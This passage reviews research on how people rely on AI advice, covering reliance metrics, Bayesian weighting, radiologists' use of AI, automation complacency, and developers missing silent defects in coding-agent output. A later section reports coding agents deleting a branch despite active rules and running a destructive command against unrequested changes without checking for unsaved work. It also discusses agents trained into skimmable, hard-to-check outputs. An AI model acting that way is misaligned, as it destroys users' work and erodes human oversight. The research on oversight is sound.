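Schoeffer and colleagues applied their analysis to an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021), in which participants followed 85.9% of the advice from an AI that was right 67.4% of the time. According to their breakdown, participants who saw static explanations accepted about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. They relied on the AI too much on average, but accepting less advice overall would not have helped unless they had also learned which advice to reject.

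The researchers also propose a score for the quality of reliance, $Q$, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given rate of following the AI to 1 for the best. They recommend it for comparing studies with different AIs. This seems risky, because the expected score for choosing at random when to follow the AI varies. For someone who follows the AI at least as often as it is right, that score is $1 - a$, where $a$ is the AI's accuracy. It is 0.3 for an AI with 70% accuracy and 0.1 for one with 90%, so a $Q$ of 0.2 would be worse than chance with the first AI but better than chance with the second.

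When a study has few decisions, a person can also beat the AI by luck. If the AI gets seven of ten decisions right, someone who follows it in seven cases picked at random has an 18.3% chance of beating it. Even with 100 decisions, the chance is about 31% if the AI is right 60% of the time and the person follows it in 95 random cases.

### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

All the measures so far judge reliance with hindsight. If an AI has a 95% chance of being right and the person's own answer has a 5% chance, following the AI is a good decision even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows these probabilities but not the outcomes. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from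 the person's own:

$$\gamma = P(\text{final} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{own answer})$$

They then calculate four average scores:

- the *baseline* $R_0$, from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better
- the *benchmark* $R$, which the ideal decision-maker gets by choosing the better option case by case
- the *constrained benchmark* $R^m$, which the ideal decision-maker gets if they have to follow the AI as often as the real person did, but can choose the cases
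- the real person's score $B$.

These divide the person's shortfall into two parts, each as a share of what the ideal decision-maker could gain over the baseline:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

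Suppose the developer and the AI reviewer disagree about 100 pieces of code. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 routine pieces, but on only 30% of the 40 that involve unusual billing rules. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the developer is right whenever the AI is wrong. A developer who always follows the AI gets 60 verdicts right on average, and one who never does gets 40. The baseline is the better of the two, 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the routine code and gets 48 + 28 = 76 right on average.

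The real developer follows the AI on 80 pieces, 54 routine and 26 unusual, and gets 62 verdicts right on average. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 80 times would choose all 60 routine pieces and 20 unusual ones, and get 68 right. Of the 16 extra right verdicts possible, the developer misses eight by following the AI too often (a reliance loss of 0.5) and six by following it in the wrong cases (a discrimination loss of 0.375), and gains the remaining two.

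Even the ideal decision-maker gets 24 verdicts wrong here, with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.7. A score of 1 on both ratios is therefore an unreasonable target when nobody can know in advance which advice is wrong.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this worsened their results very little. Nearly all their loss was discrimination loss. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have achieved little, because they lacked a way to tell which answers to doubt.

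In Lai and Tan's (2019) experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing complementary performance. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's straight away.

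The method's main weakness is that researchers have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could know. When every case is a different text, they have no repeated cases from which to estimate probabilities. Guo and colleagues' main calculation in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers, which probably exaggerates the discrimination loss. A more cautious calculation that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions, so the general finding is more credible than the exact estimates of the loss. The researchers acknowledge that discrimination loss also combines two different errors, since a person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right on a case or how likely they are to be right themselves.

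### Different names for the same behaviour

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten took the traditional approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third, which concerns whether technology dominates the person's decision. The approaches have different terms for the same behavior, which can be confusing. When someone starts with a wrong answer, gets right advice and changes their mind, the traditional term is "appropriate reliance", Schemmer and colleagues' term is "correct AI reliance", and the third approach's term is "beneficial over-reliance".

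Sixteen of the studies reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine RSR. Even a shared name doesn't guarantee a shared formula. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as right first answers that bad advice overturned, divided by all initial disagreements. For the developer with 100 verdicts, that is 3/40, or 7.5%, compared with 52% and 20% by the two earlier methods. (The appendix also prints the weight of advice upside down.)

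The review found that attempts to improve reliance had mixed results, which may be partly due to these definitions. An intervention that makes people more willing to switch to the AI's answer could look helpful in a study of under-reliance and harmful in a study of over-reliance.

Most of these measures also work only when each case has one right answer and the person either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI is often used for tasks with no single right answer. A developer can keep half of an agent's code and rewrite the rest, and many versions may be correct. Planting defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with the billing code, partly solves this problem, because researchers can count how many known errors a person lets through. But that count measures only over-reliance. To measure under-reliance, researchers would also have to count how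 often people throw out or rewrite correct code.

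## How people weigh an AI prediction against the evidence

Counting right and wrong decisions can show that someone relies on an AI too much or too little, but not why. A person who accepts a wrong answer may have given the AI too much weight or hardly looked at the evidence. To tell these errors apart, Rastogi and colleagues turned their picture of the three spaces into a mathematical model of how people weigh an AI's output.

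### The biased Bayesian model

Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a class. They start with some expectation, then see the student's record and an AI's prediction. Under Bayes' rule, a rational person would multiply the prior odds of a pass by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the student passes, divided by its probability if the student fails. A ratio of 3 supports a pass as strongly as a ratio of 1/3 supports a fail.

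Multiplying the ratios in this way is correct only if the record and the AI's prediction are independent of each other, given the true outcome. Rastogi and colleagues assume that people perceive them as independent. They then put an exponent on each term, so that it can count for more or less than it should:

$$P(Y \mid D, f(M)) \propto P(D \mid Y)^{\alpha}\; P(f(M) \mid Y)^{\beta}\; P(Y)^{\gamma}$$

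Here $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ is the record and $f(M)$ is the AI's output. All three exponents equal 1 for a rational person. Anchoring on the AI means $\beta$ is greater than 1, and confirmation bias means $\gamma$, the exponent on the prior, is greater than 1. Changes in $\alpha$ represent selective use of the evidence. A $\beta$ below −1 represents the weak evidence effect, since a negative exponent reverses the AI's influence.

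Take even prior odds, a record that counts 3 to 1 against a pass, and an AI whose "pass" is worth 2 to 1. With every exponent at 1, the odds of a pass are

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 \times 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

or a probability of 40%, so the person predicts a fail. With $\beta = 2$, the AI's ratio becomes $2^2 = 4$ and the odds become 4/3, or 57%, so the person predicts a pass. The answer flips when $\beta$ reaches about 1.6. Confirmation bias has no effect here, because even odds stay even whatever the exponent. But if the person had started at 2 to 1 in favour of a pass and had no AI, $\gamma = 2$ would have flipped the answer in the same way.

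A yes-or-no answer shows only which outcome a person thinks is more likely. If $\beta$, the weight on the AI's prediction, stays at 1 but $\alpha$, the weight on the record, falls to 0.5, the odds of a pass are about 1.15 and the person again predicts a pass. Someone who skims the record can therefore give the same answer as someone who gives the AI too much weight.

### Does more time reduce anchoring?

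One explanation of anchoring is that moving away from an answer takes effort, so people stop as soon as they reach something plausible. More time should then help. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 people recruited online, who used ten facts about each student to predict a pass or a fail. After 15 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 36 students with the AI's predictions in view. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, as it was on the practice cases. For eight of the 36 students, they took a correct prediction and showed its opposite. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and could not move on early. (Enforced waiting is a simple kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer.)

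Participants disagreed with the planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI about the other students near 10% of the time at every time limit, so the extra time did not just make people disagree more in general. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the extra 15 seconds of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

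Agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of anchoring. In the model, a higher $\beta$ makes agreement more likely, but so does a lower $\alpha$, and a person with ten seconds may not have finished reading the record. The experiment had no group without the AI, so it didn't measure how much extra time helps by itself.

Agreement also depends on what people believe about the AI. The planted errors meant that the predictions shown were right only 58.3% of the time. If errors are equally common in both directions, a prediction from an AI that is 85% accurate should multiply the odds of the predicted outcome by 5.7, while one from an AI that is 58.3% accurate should multiply them by 1.4. Someone who believed the researchers' figure of 85% and applied Bayes' rule perfectly would therefore behave as if $\beta$ were about 5. Their mistake would be a false belief about the AI, and more time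 on each student would do little to correct it.

The second experiment, with 479 people, allowed more time for low-confidence cases, where the AI gave its own answer a probability below 75%. The AI now used only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information that it lacked. Everyone judged the same 40 students, half of them low-confidence cases.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on the AI's low-confidence errors |
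|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time by confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time by confidence, with confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference to accuracy on the low-confidence errors. Accuracy on them rose to 43.8% only when participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". No group saw these labels with a constant time limit, so the labels alone may explain the improvement. Participants who got extra time without labels agreed with the AI's high-confidence predictions less often than the constant-time group did (84% against 88%). The researchers suspect that long waits for only the low-confidence predictions made the AI seem worse than it was. Overall accuracy hardly differed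 between the groups, and none was more accurate than people working alone.

Seeing a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by much more than any remedy raised it. On cases the AI got wrong with low confidence, people given the same 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time without the AI and 37.5% with it. This is better evidence of the AI's influence than the first experiment, but it still does not show that the influence was too strong. Giving any weight to a wrong prediction pulls people towards the error, so even a perfect Bayesian would usually do worse with the AI on cases selected because the AI got them wrong. The same weight helps when the AI is right, and here the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

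In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. Time pressure therefore seems to increase the AI's influence, although earlier studies had conflicting results.

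Neither weight is obviously too high, since the best weight would be one half if the two estimates were independent and equally good. Part of the experts' apparent movement towards the AI may also have come from looking at the same tissue a second time, and no group repeated the task without the AI to check this. On average, the experts' estimates got closer to the truth with the AI. But in 560 assessments of whether tumour cells exceeded 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon 38 correct judgements, while right advice led them to correct only 29 mistakes.

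### Experts who give the AI too little weight

A much larger experiment found the opposite error. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. Sixty-eight of the radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI's predictions, so the researchers could estimate how the predictions changed the radiologists' beliefs.

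The radiologists gave a probability for each condition on a slider, so the data show how much their estimates changed. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five specialist chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions cut the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history did help, bringing their probabilities 4% closer to the standard.

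Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data across 15 findings, counting each judgement as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so any average gain was small. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. This is plausible because weighing advice well requires some sense of how good one's own judgement is. However, the link was not statistically significant with a finer measure of calibration.

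To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues used a model much like the biased Bayesian one, but with the prior and the radiologist's own reading combined in a single term:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The best-fitting weights were $b = 0.26$ for the AI and $d = 0.88$ for the radiologist's own judgement. At a weight of 0.26, an AI prediction worth 16 to 1 moves a radiologist only about as far as one worth 2 to 1 should. (The study first came out in 2023, and these estimates are from the version of August 2026.)

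Reluctance to accept an AI's findings may fade with use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned which findings to believe, or they may have got used to agreeing. Some of their disagreements with the AI look mistaken. When radiologists diagnosed an embolism but the AI found none, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no embolism according to both the radiologist and the AI, though treatment could have cleared some of them.

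### Counting the same evidence twice

AI assistance had no average effect on radiologists' accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Underweighting the AI's prediction cannot explain the losses, because a radiologist who moves toward the best available judgement, but not far enough, still ends up closer to it than without the AI.

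The researchers attribute the harm to a second error, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 30%. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 30%. The AI's prediction is also 30%, based only on the same shadow. It adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%.

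A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent will take it as fresh support. It corresponds to odds of 3/7, compared with 1/9 for the average patient, which is a likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds by this ratio gives

$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times \tfrac{27}{7} \approx 1.65$$

or a probability of 62%, because the shadow has counted twice. With the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the answer is 40%. That is still too high, but much less so. In this case, underweighting the AI limits the damage from double counting, and persuading the radiologist to trust the AI more would make the judgement worse.

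The example also suggests why uncertain predictions did the most harm. When a condition is rare, a prediction of 30% is well above the average, so it leads people to raise their estimates. In the experiment, radiologists who saw predictions between 20% and 60% gave higher probabilities than they did without the AI, whereas Agarwal and colleagues calculated that someone who allowed for the overlap would have given lower ones. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent meant moving in the wrong direction, and in those cases the AI made radiologists less accurate.

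A model in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted the data clearly worse. The AI's weight was only 0.53 even in that model, so radiologists underweighted it under either model. The evidence for double counting is less direct, because the researchers had to infer what each radiologist saw in an image from the probabilities the radiologist reported. They also had not registered this comparison of models in advance. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct both errors, most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

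How much harm double counting does depends on how much information the two share. In Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person in this model knows how precise each source is but treats the two as independent. If $\lambda$ is below one half, even a weak AI helps. If it is higher, the AI makes the person's estimates worse on average unless its precision exceeds

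$$(\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$$

where $\tau_0$ is the precision of the prior and $\tau_H$ that of the person's own information. (Precision is one divided by the variance.) If both are 1 and the overlap is 70%, the AI needs a precision above 0.8 to be of any help.

This theoretical result assumes that people give the AI its full weight, which the radiologists did not do. In the same model, a person who gives a weak AI 0.26 of its full weight loses accuracy only if the overlap exceeds about 87%.

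Overlap also complicates the anchoring results. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, participants could see every fact that the AI used, so the AI added no new evidence, though it could still help people who combined the facts badly. In the model, $\beta = 1$ is considered rational, but someone who had already weighed the facts properly would have counted seven of them twice even at $\beta = 1$.

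## Losing track of work that an AI carries out

The radiologists could see the X-ray and made the diagnosis themselves, but when an AI carries out the work, a person first has to find out what it did. People who monitor an automated system tend to know less about its state than people who do the work by hand, and they are slower to take over when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

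### Why watching teaches less than doing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained the problem with examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of it, made up of the results of earlier predictions and decisions, which is more useful than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only monitors an automatic system has no such picture when an alarm goes off, so they have to act on very little information or lose time gathering more.

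Writing code builds a similar picture. A developer who writes the billing function has to decide how a refund changes the total. Someone who receives the finished function doesn't have to make that decision, so they may not think about refunds.

People who monitor also stop paying attention. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes an experiment in which prolonged work weakened people's ability to direct their attention deliberately, but conspicuous things still caught it. A tired developer would probably notice a red error message, but might not look for a missing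 refund test.

Automation can also hide signs of trouble. An automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A coding agent that keeps revising its work until the checks pass may have a similar effect, because the developer sees that the checks passed but not the earlier difficulties.

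Over the years, monitoring also erodes the skills it requires. People learn a process by controlling it and seeing the results, and that knowledge fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most successful systems might therefore need the most training, since their operators would get the least practice. Even a skilled monitor has to check a system that engineers installed because it does the work better than the operator. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

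Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in a 1995 experiment. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The researchers varied how much control participants kept and measured how quickly they made decisions after the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions, and how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing of information most likely caused this loss.

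The experiment supports the idea that doing part of the work helps people take over the rest, but it measured how fast people recovered from a breakdown. A developer with faulty code usually has time to study it, and their main difficulty is noticing that anything is wrong.

### How consistent is the effect?

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, including this one, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It defined a higher degree of automation as a system doing more of a given stage of the work or taking on later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The meta-analysis found that more automation helps while the system works but leaves people worse off when it fails. The analysts call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther.

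| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

To calculate these correlations, the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated any two as tied if they did not differ significantly. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell each time. The averages therefore show how consistent the effects were, not how large. An experiment in which automation slowed recovery by a second could score the same as one in which it slowed recovery by a minute.

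The evidence for the losses is weaker than the evidence for the gains. More automation made recovery worse in five of nine experiments. It lowered awareness in five of eleven and raised it in two. The analysts used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. With two-sided tests, neither average effect would differ significantly from zero. The analysts also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of low awareness, so the awareness figure partly measures performance.

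Recovery seemed to suffer most when automation went beyond analysing information and started choosing actions. In the experiments where it did, the average correlation with recovery was −0.90. That would be a concern for users of coding agents, which choose actions and carry them out. However, the individual results imply that only two of these six experiments measured recovery, and some of the meta-analysis's authors ran both.

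Most of the pooled experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, and did not find the trade-off. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied that the study was not a proper test. Three of the four people who wrote this reply had worked on the meta-analysis. One null result can't refute the effect, but there is little evidence that it holds for experts, who took part in only three of the 18 experiments. Worse recovery is probably best seen as a common risk of automation rather than an inevitable result.

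### Checking a coding agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues began their research on coding agents by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. These users checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry, which is often sensible. But past success also made them check less, and one described becoming "mindless" once the AI was doing a good job. Users could also stay busy without paying attention. One described long exchanges spent mostly telling the AI that something hadn't worked and asking for a fix. Some people knew they had stopped checking, while others realised only when something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

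In the experiment that followed, which included the billing task, each of the 36 participants did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task and had a *silent defect* in another, where the code was wrong but passed the checks. In the remaining task, the first version failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers report that participants readily identified these visible failures. Participants could not hand over their work until the checks passed, so the failures were hard to miss.

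Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

To describe what went wrong, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. The researchers measured it by asking for ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
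- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running tests or asking the agent questions.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

Behavioural oversight was common, with participants doing at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of those 65, however, the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without naming anything specific to look for, and the defect was never fixed. In five more tasks, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but missed its meaning, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Those last four also count as failures of effective oversight, so the measure combines noticing a problem with being able to solve it. These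 37 tasks and the six with no extra checks account for all 43 misses.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The number of people who did extra checks hardly changed, but their checks worked better:

| Stage reached on the silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
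| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Participants improved most clearly at recognising the defect. When they had evidence of it, they understood what it meant in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They may have learned what such defects look like, or become suspicious. One said that failing a task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Every participant saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. People did better later in the session, so declining vigilance probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

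Participants' confidence that the code met every requirement was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, after they had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, so seeing those results did not clearly improve their calibration.

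Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings did not show which people were more thorough, since one person's 4 could mean as much checking as another's 3. People also gave the ratings after finishing the task, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

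Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, so the difference doesn't show that more checking would have exposed the missed defects. Participants spent 62% of their time without typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged oversight by how much people typed could therefore mistake careful reviewers for disengaged ones.

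A visible failure may make people more careful, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. This fits the interviewees' accounts of relaxing after a success. The second figure comes from six people, though, and the published counts are inconsistent. The overall results imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, but these two groups contain 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

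### Will people adapt?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. It also asks for permission so often that people stop looking closely at what they approve. People do less of the work themselves and lose the skills they need to judge it.

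Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the agents too. If a company trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later mistakes would then be harder to catch. This loop is a hypothesis, but it could happen without the company intending it.

An obvious objection is that people will adapt. They learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so today's lapses may belong to a transitional period. Mitchell and colleagues give three replies:

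1. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. Following a plan with many steps while the agent carries it out is much more demanding than judging a document.
2. There are already signs of harm. Users report trouble staying engaged, and a study using EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.
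3. Agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them, and improvements in reasoning can make some failures worse, such as inventing the output of a software tool.

The first reply is the most convincing, at least for agents that act while someone watches. A developer reviewing a finished function is closer to someone judging a document. The EEG result is weak support, because reduced connectivity during essay writing may only mean that people did less of the writing, not that they became worse at spotting errors. The third reply omits that a better agent may also make fewer errors for people to catch, although Bainbridge would point out that people then get less practice at catching them.

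Dissanayake and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Participants adapted quickly, with the share of silent defects they fixed rising from 28% to 51% within a single session. But those with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest. The share fixed did increase with skill in Python, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

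One possible explanation is that the participants found out which of their solutions had failed. In ordinary work, a developer may not learn about a silent defect until a customer complains months later, or may never learn about it. People probably learn to oversee agents by using them only if they find out which mistakes they missed. And if Mitchell and colleagues are right that heavy use erodes programming skill, it could weaken the ability that helped most in this experiment.

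### When the agent acts before anyone checks

People can review finished code later, but an agent with permission to delete files or publish code can do damage immediately. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports by users of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. In each incident, the user had relied on some boundary when they let the agent continue without asking for permission. The boundary might be a setting, a written instruction or just the agent's past behavior.

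In 17 incidents, the control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered. One user kept safety rules in a project subfolder. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one tool, so they did not apply when the agent edited files through typed commands. One such edit put an invisible character into a file. The user noticed days later, after the corrupted file had reached the backups.

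In five other incidents, people treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it. In another five, they did not know that the agent or tool had a particular capability. Only three involved a control that failed even though the person had understood it correctly. In one of these, the agent twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code) after the user had confirmed that 14 rules against dangerous commands were active.

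Most of these people were therefore wrong first about what would restrain the agent, and then about the state of their files. Reading the agent's output more carefully might not have corrected the first mistake. In one case, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's own safeguards for three days while the tool's diagnostic check reported no problem.

Nobody in the 30 incidents noticed the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during it, five afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 only once there was damage. The zero means little, because Yan selected incidents in which something consequential had already happened, and a user who spotted the danger in time would have had much less to report. Yan also chose well-documented cases and was the only person to code them, so the counts can't show how common such failures are.

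The reports are more informative about what happened after people noticed a problem. Their interventions fully contained it in six incidents, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the rest, people did not try to intervene or the outcome is unknown. One person told an agent to stop making edits they had not asked for. The agent stopped, then ran a destructive command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. In another incident, a task was finished after an unexpected shutdown, but two restarts later the newer conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint was back, with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it, because the agent might have repeated steps that already had real effects.

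## Judging how accurate the AI is

People often estimate an AI's accuracy from its track record, as when someone lets a coding agent act without asking them for permission because it has behaved well so far. They also go by published accuracy figures, how fluent and sure the AI sounds, and how often it agrees with them. Any of these cues can give a wrong estimate, or one that is right on average but doesn't help them judge whether the AI is right in a particular case.

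### Published figures and track records

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment that separated the effect of an AI's stated accuracy on trust from the effect of the accuracy people observed. The researchers asked 1,994 people online to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made 40 predictions, and after each one saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. Some people got no information about the AI's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true, because the researchers had built a model with each accuracy, but all four models gave the same answers to the 40 cases. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and the AI's, which was 80%.

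Before this feedback, people switched to the AI's answer more often if its published accuracy was 90% or 95%. They treated an AI with no published figure much like one with 60% or 70%. Published accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the AI got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After a perfect score, people still followed an AI with a published accuracy of 90% significantly more than one with 60%, but after a score of 55% the difference was no longer significant.

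Some of this is sensible, because an AI that is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the published figure. Its chance of getting 11 or fewer is below one in 10,000, so a score of 55% is a good reason to ignore the figure. But an AI that is right 60% of the time is just as unlikely to get all 20 right, and people who saw that happen still judged the AI less favourably because of the 60% figure. Perhaps people lower their opinion of an AI more readily than they raise it. A third experiment, which used published figures of 50% and 90%, makes this less clear, since the published figure kept some influence at every observed score, even 55%.

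People also seem to have judged the AI by comparing its performance with their own. In an exploratory analysis, their trust tended to rise after the feedback if the AI had outperformed them, unless its accuracy was far below the published figure. Someone who is bad at a task may therefore come to trust a mediocre AI.

### Knowing where the AI fails

Even with a correct figure for the AI's overall accuracy, a developer can't tell which code to check. For that, they need a mental model of the AI's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A simple and consistent boundary, such as "it fails on refunds", is much easier to learn than one that depends on several features at once or changes from day to day.

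Suppose an AI reviewer judges 100 pieces of code, 20 of which handle refunds. It gets 85 right, and all 15 of its mistakes are in the refund code. A developer who knows this reviews the 20 refund pieces, gets 18 right, and accepts the AI's verdict on the other 80. Together they get 98 right. A developer who knew only that the AI was 85% accurate would not know which pieces to check.

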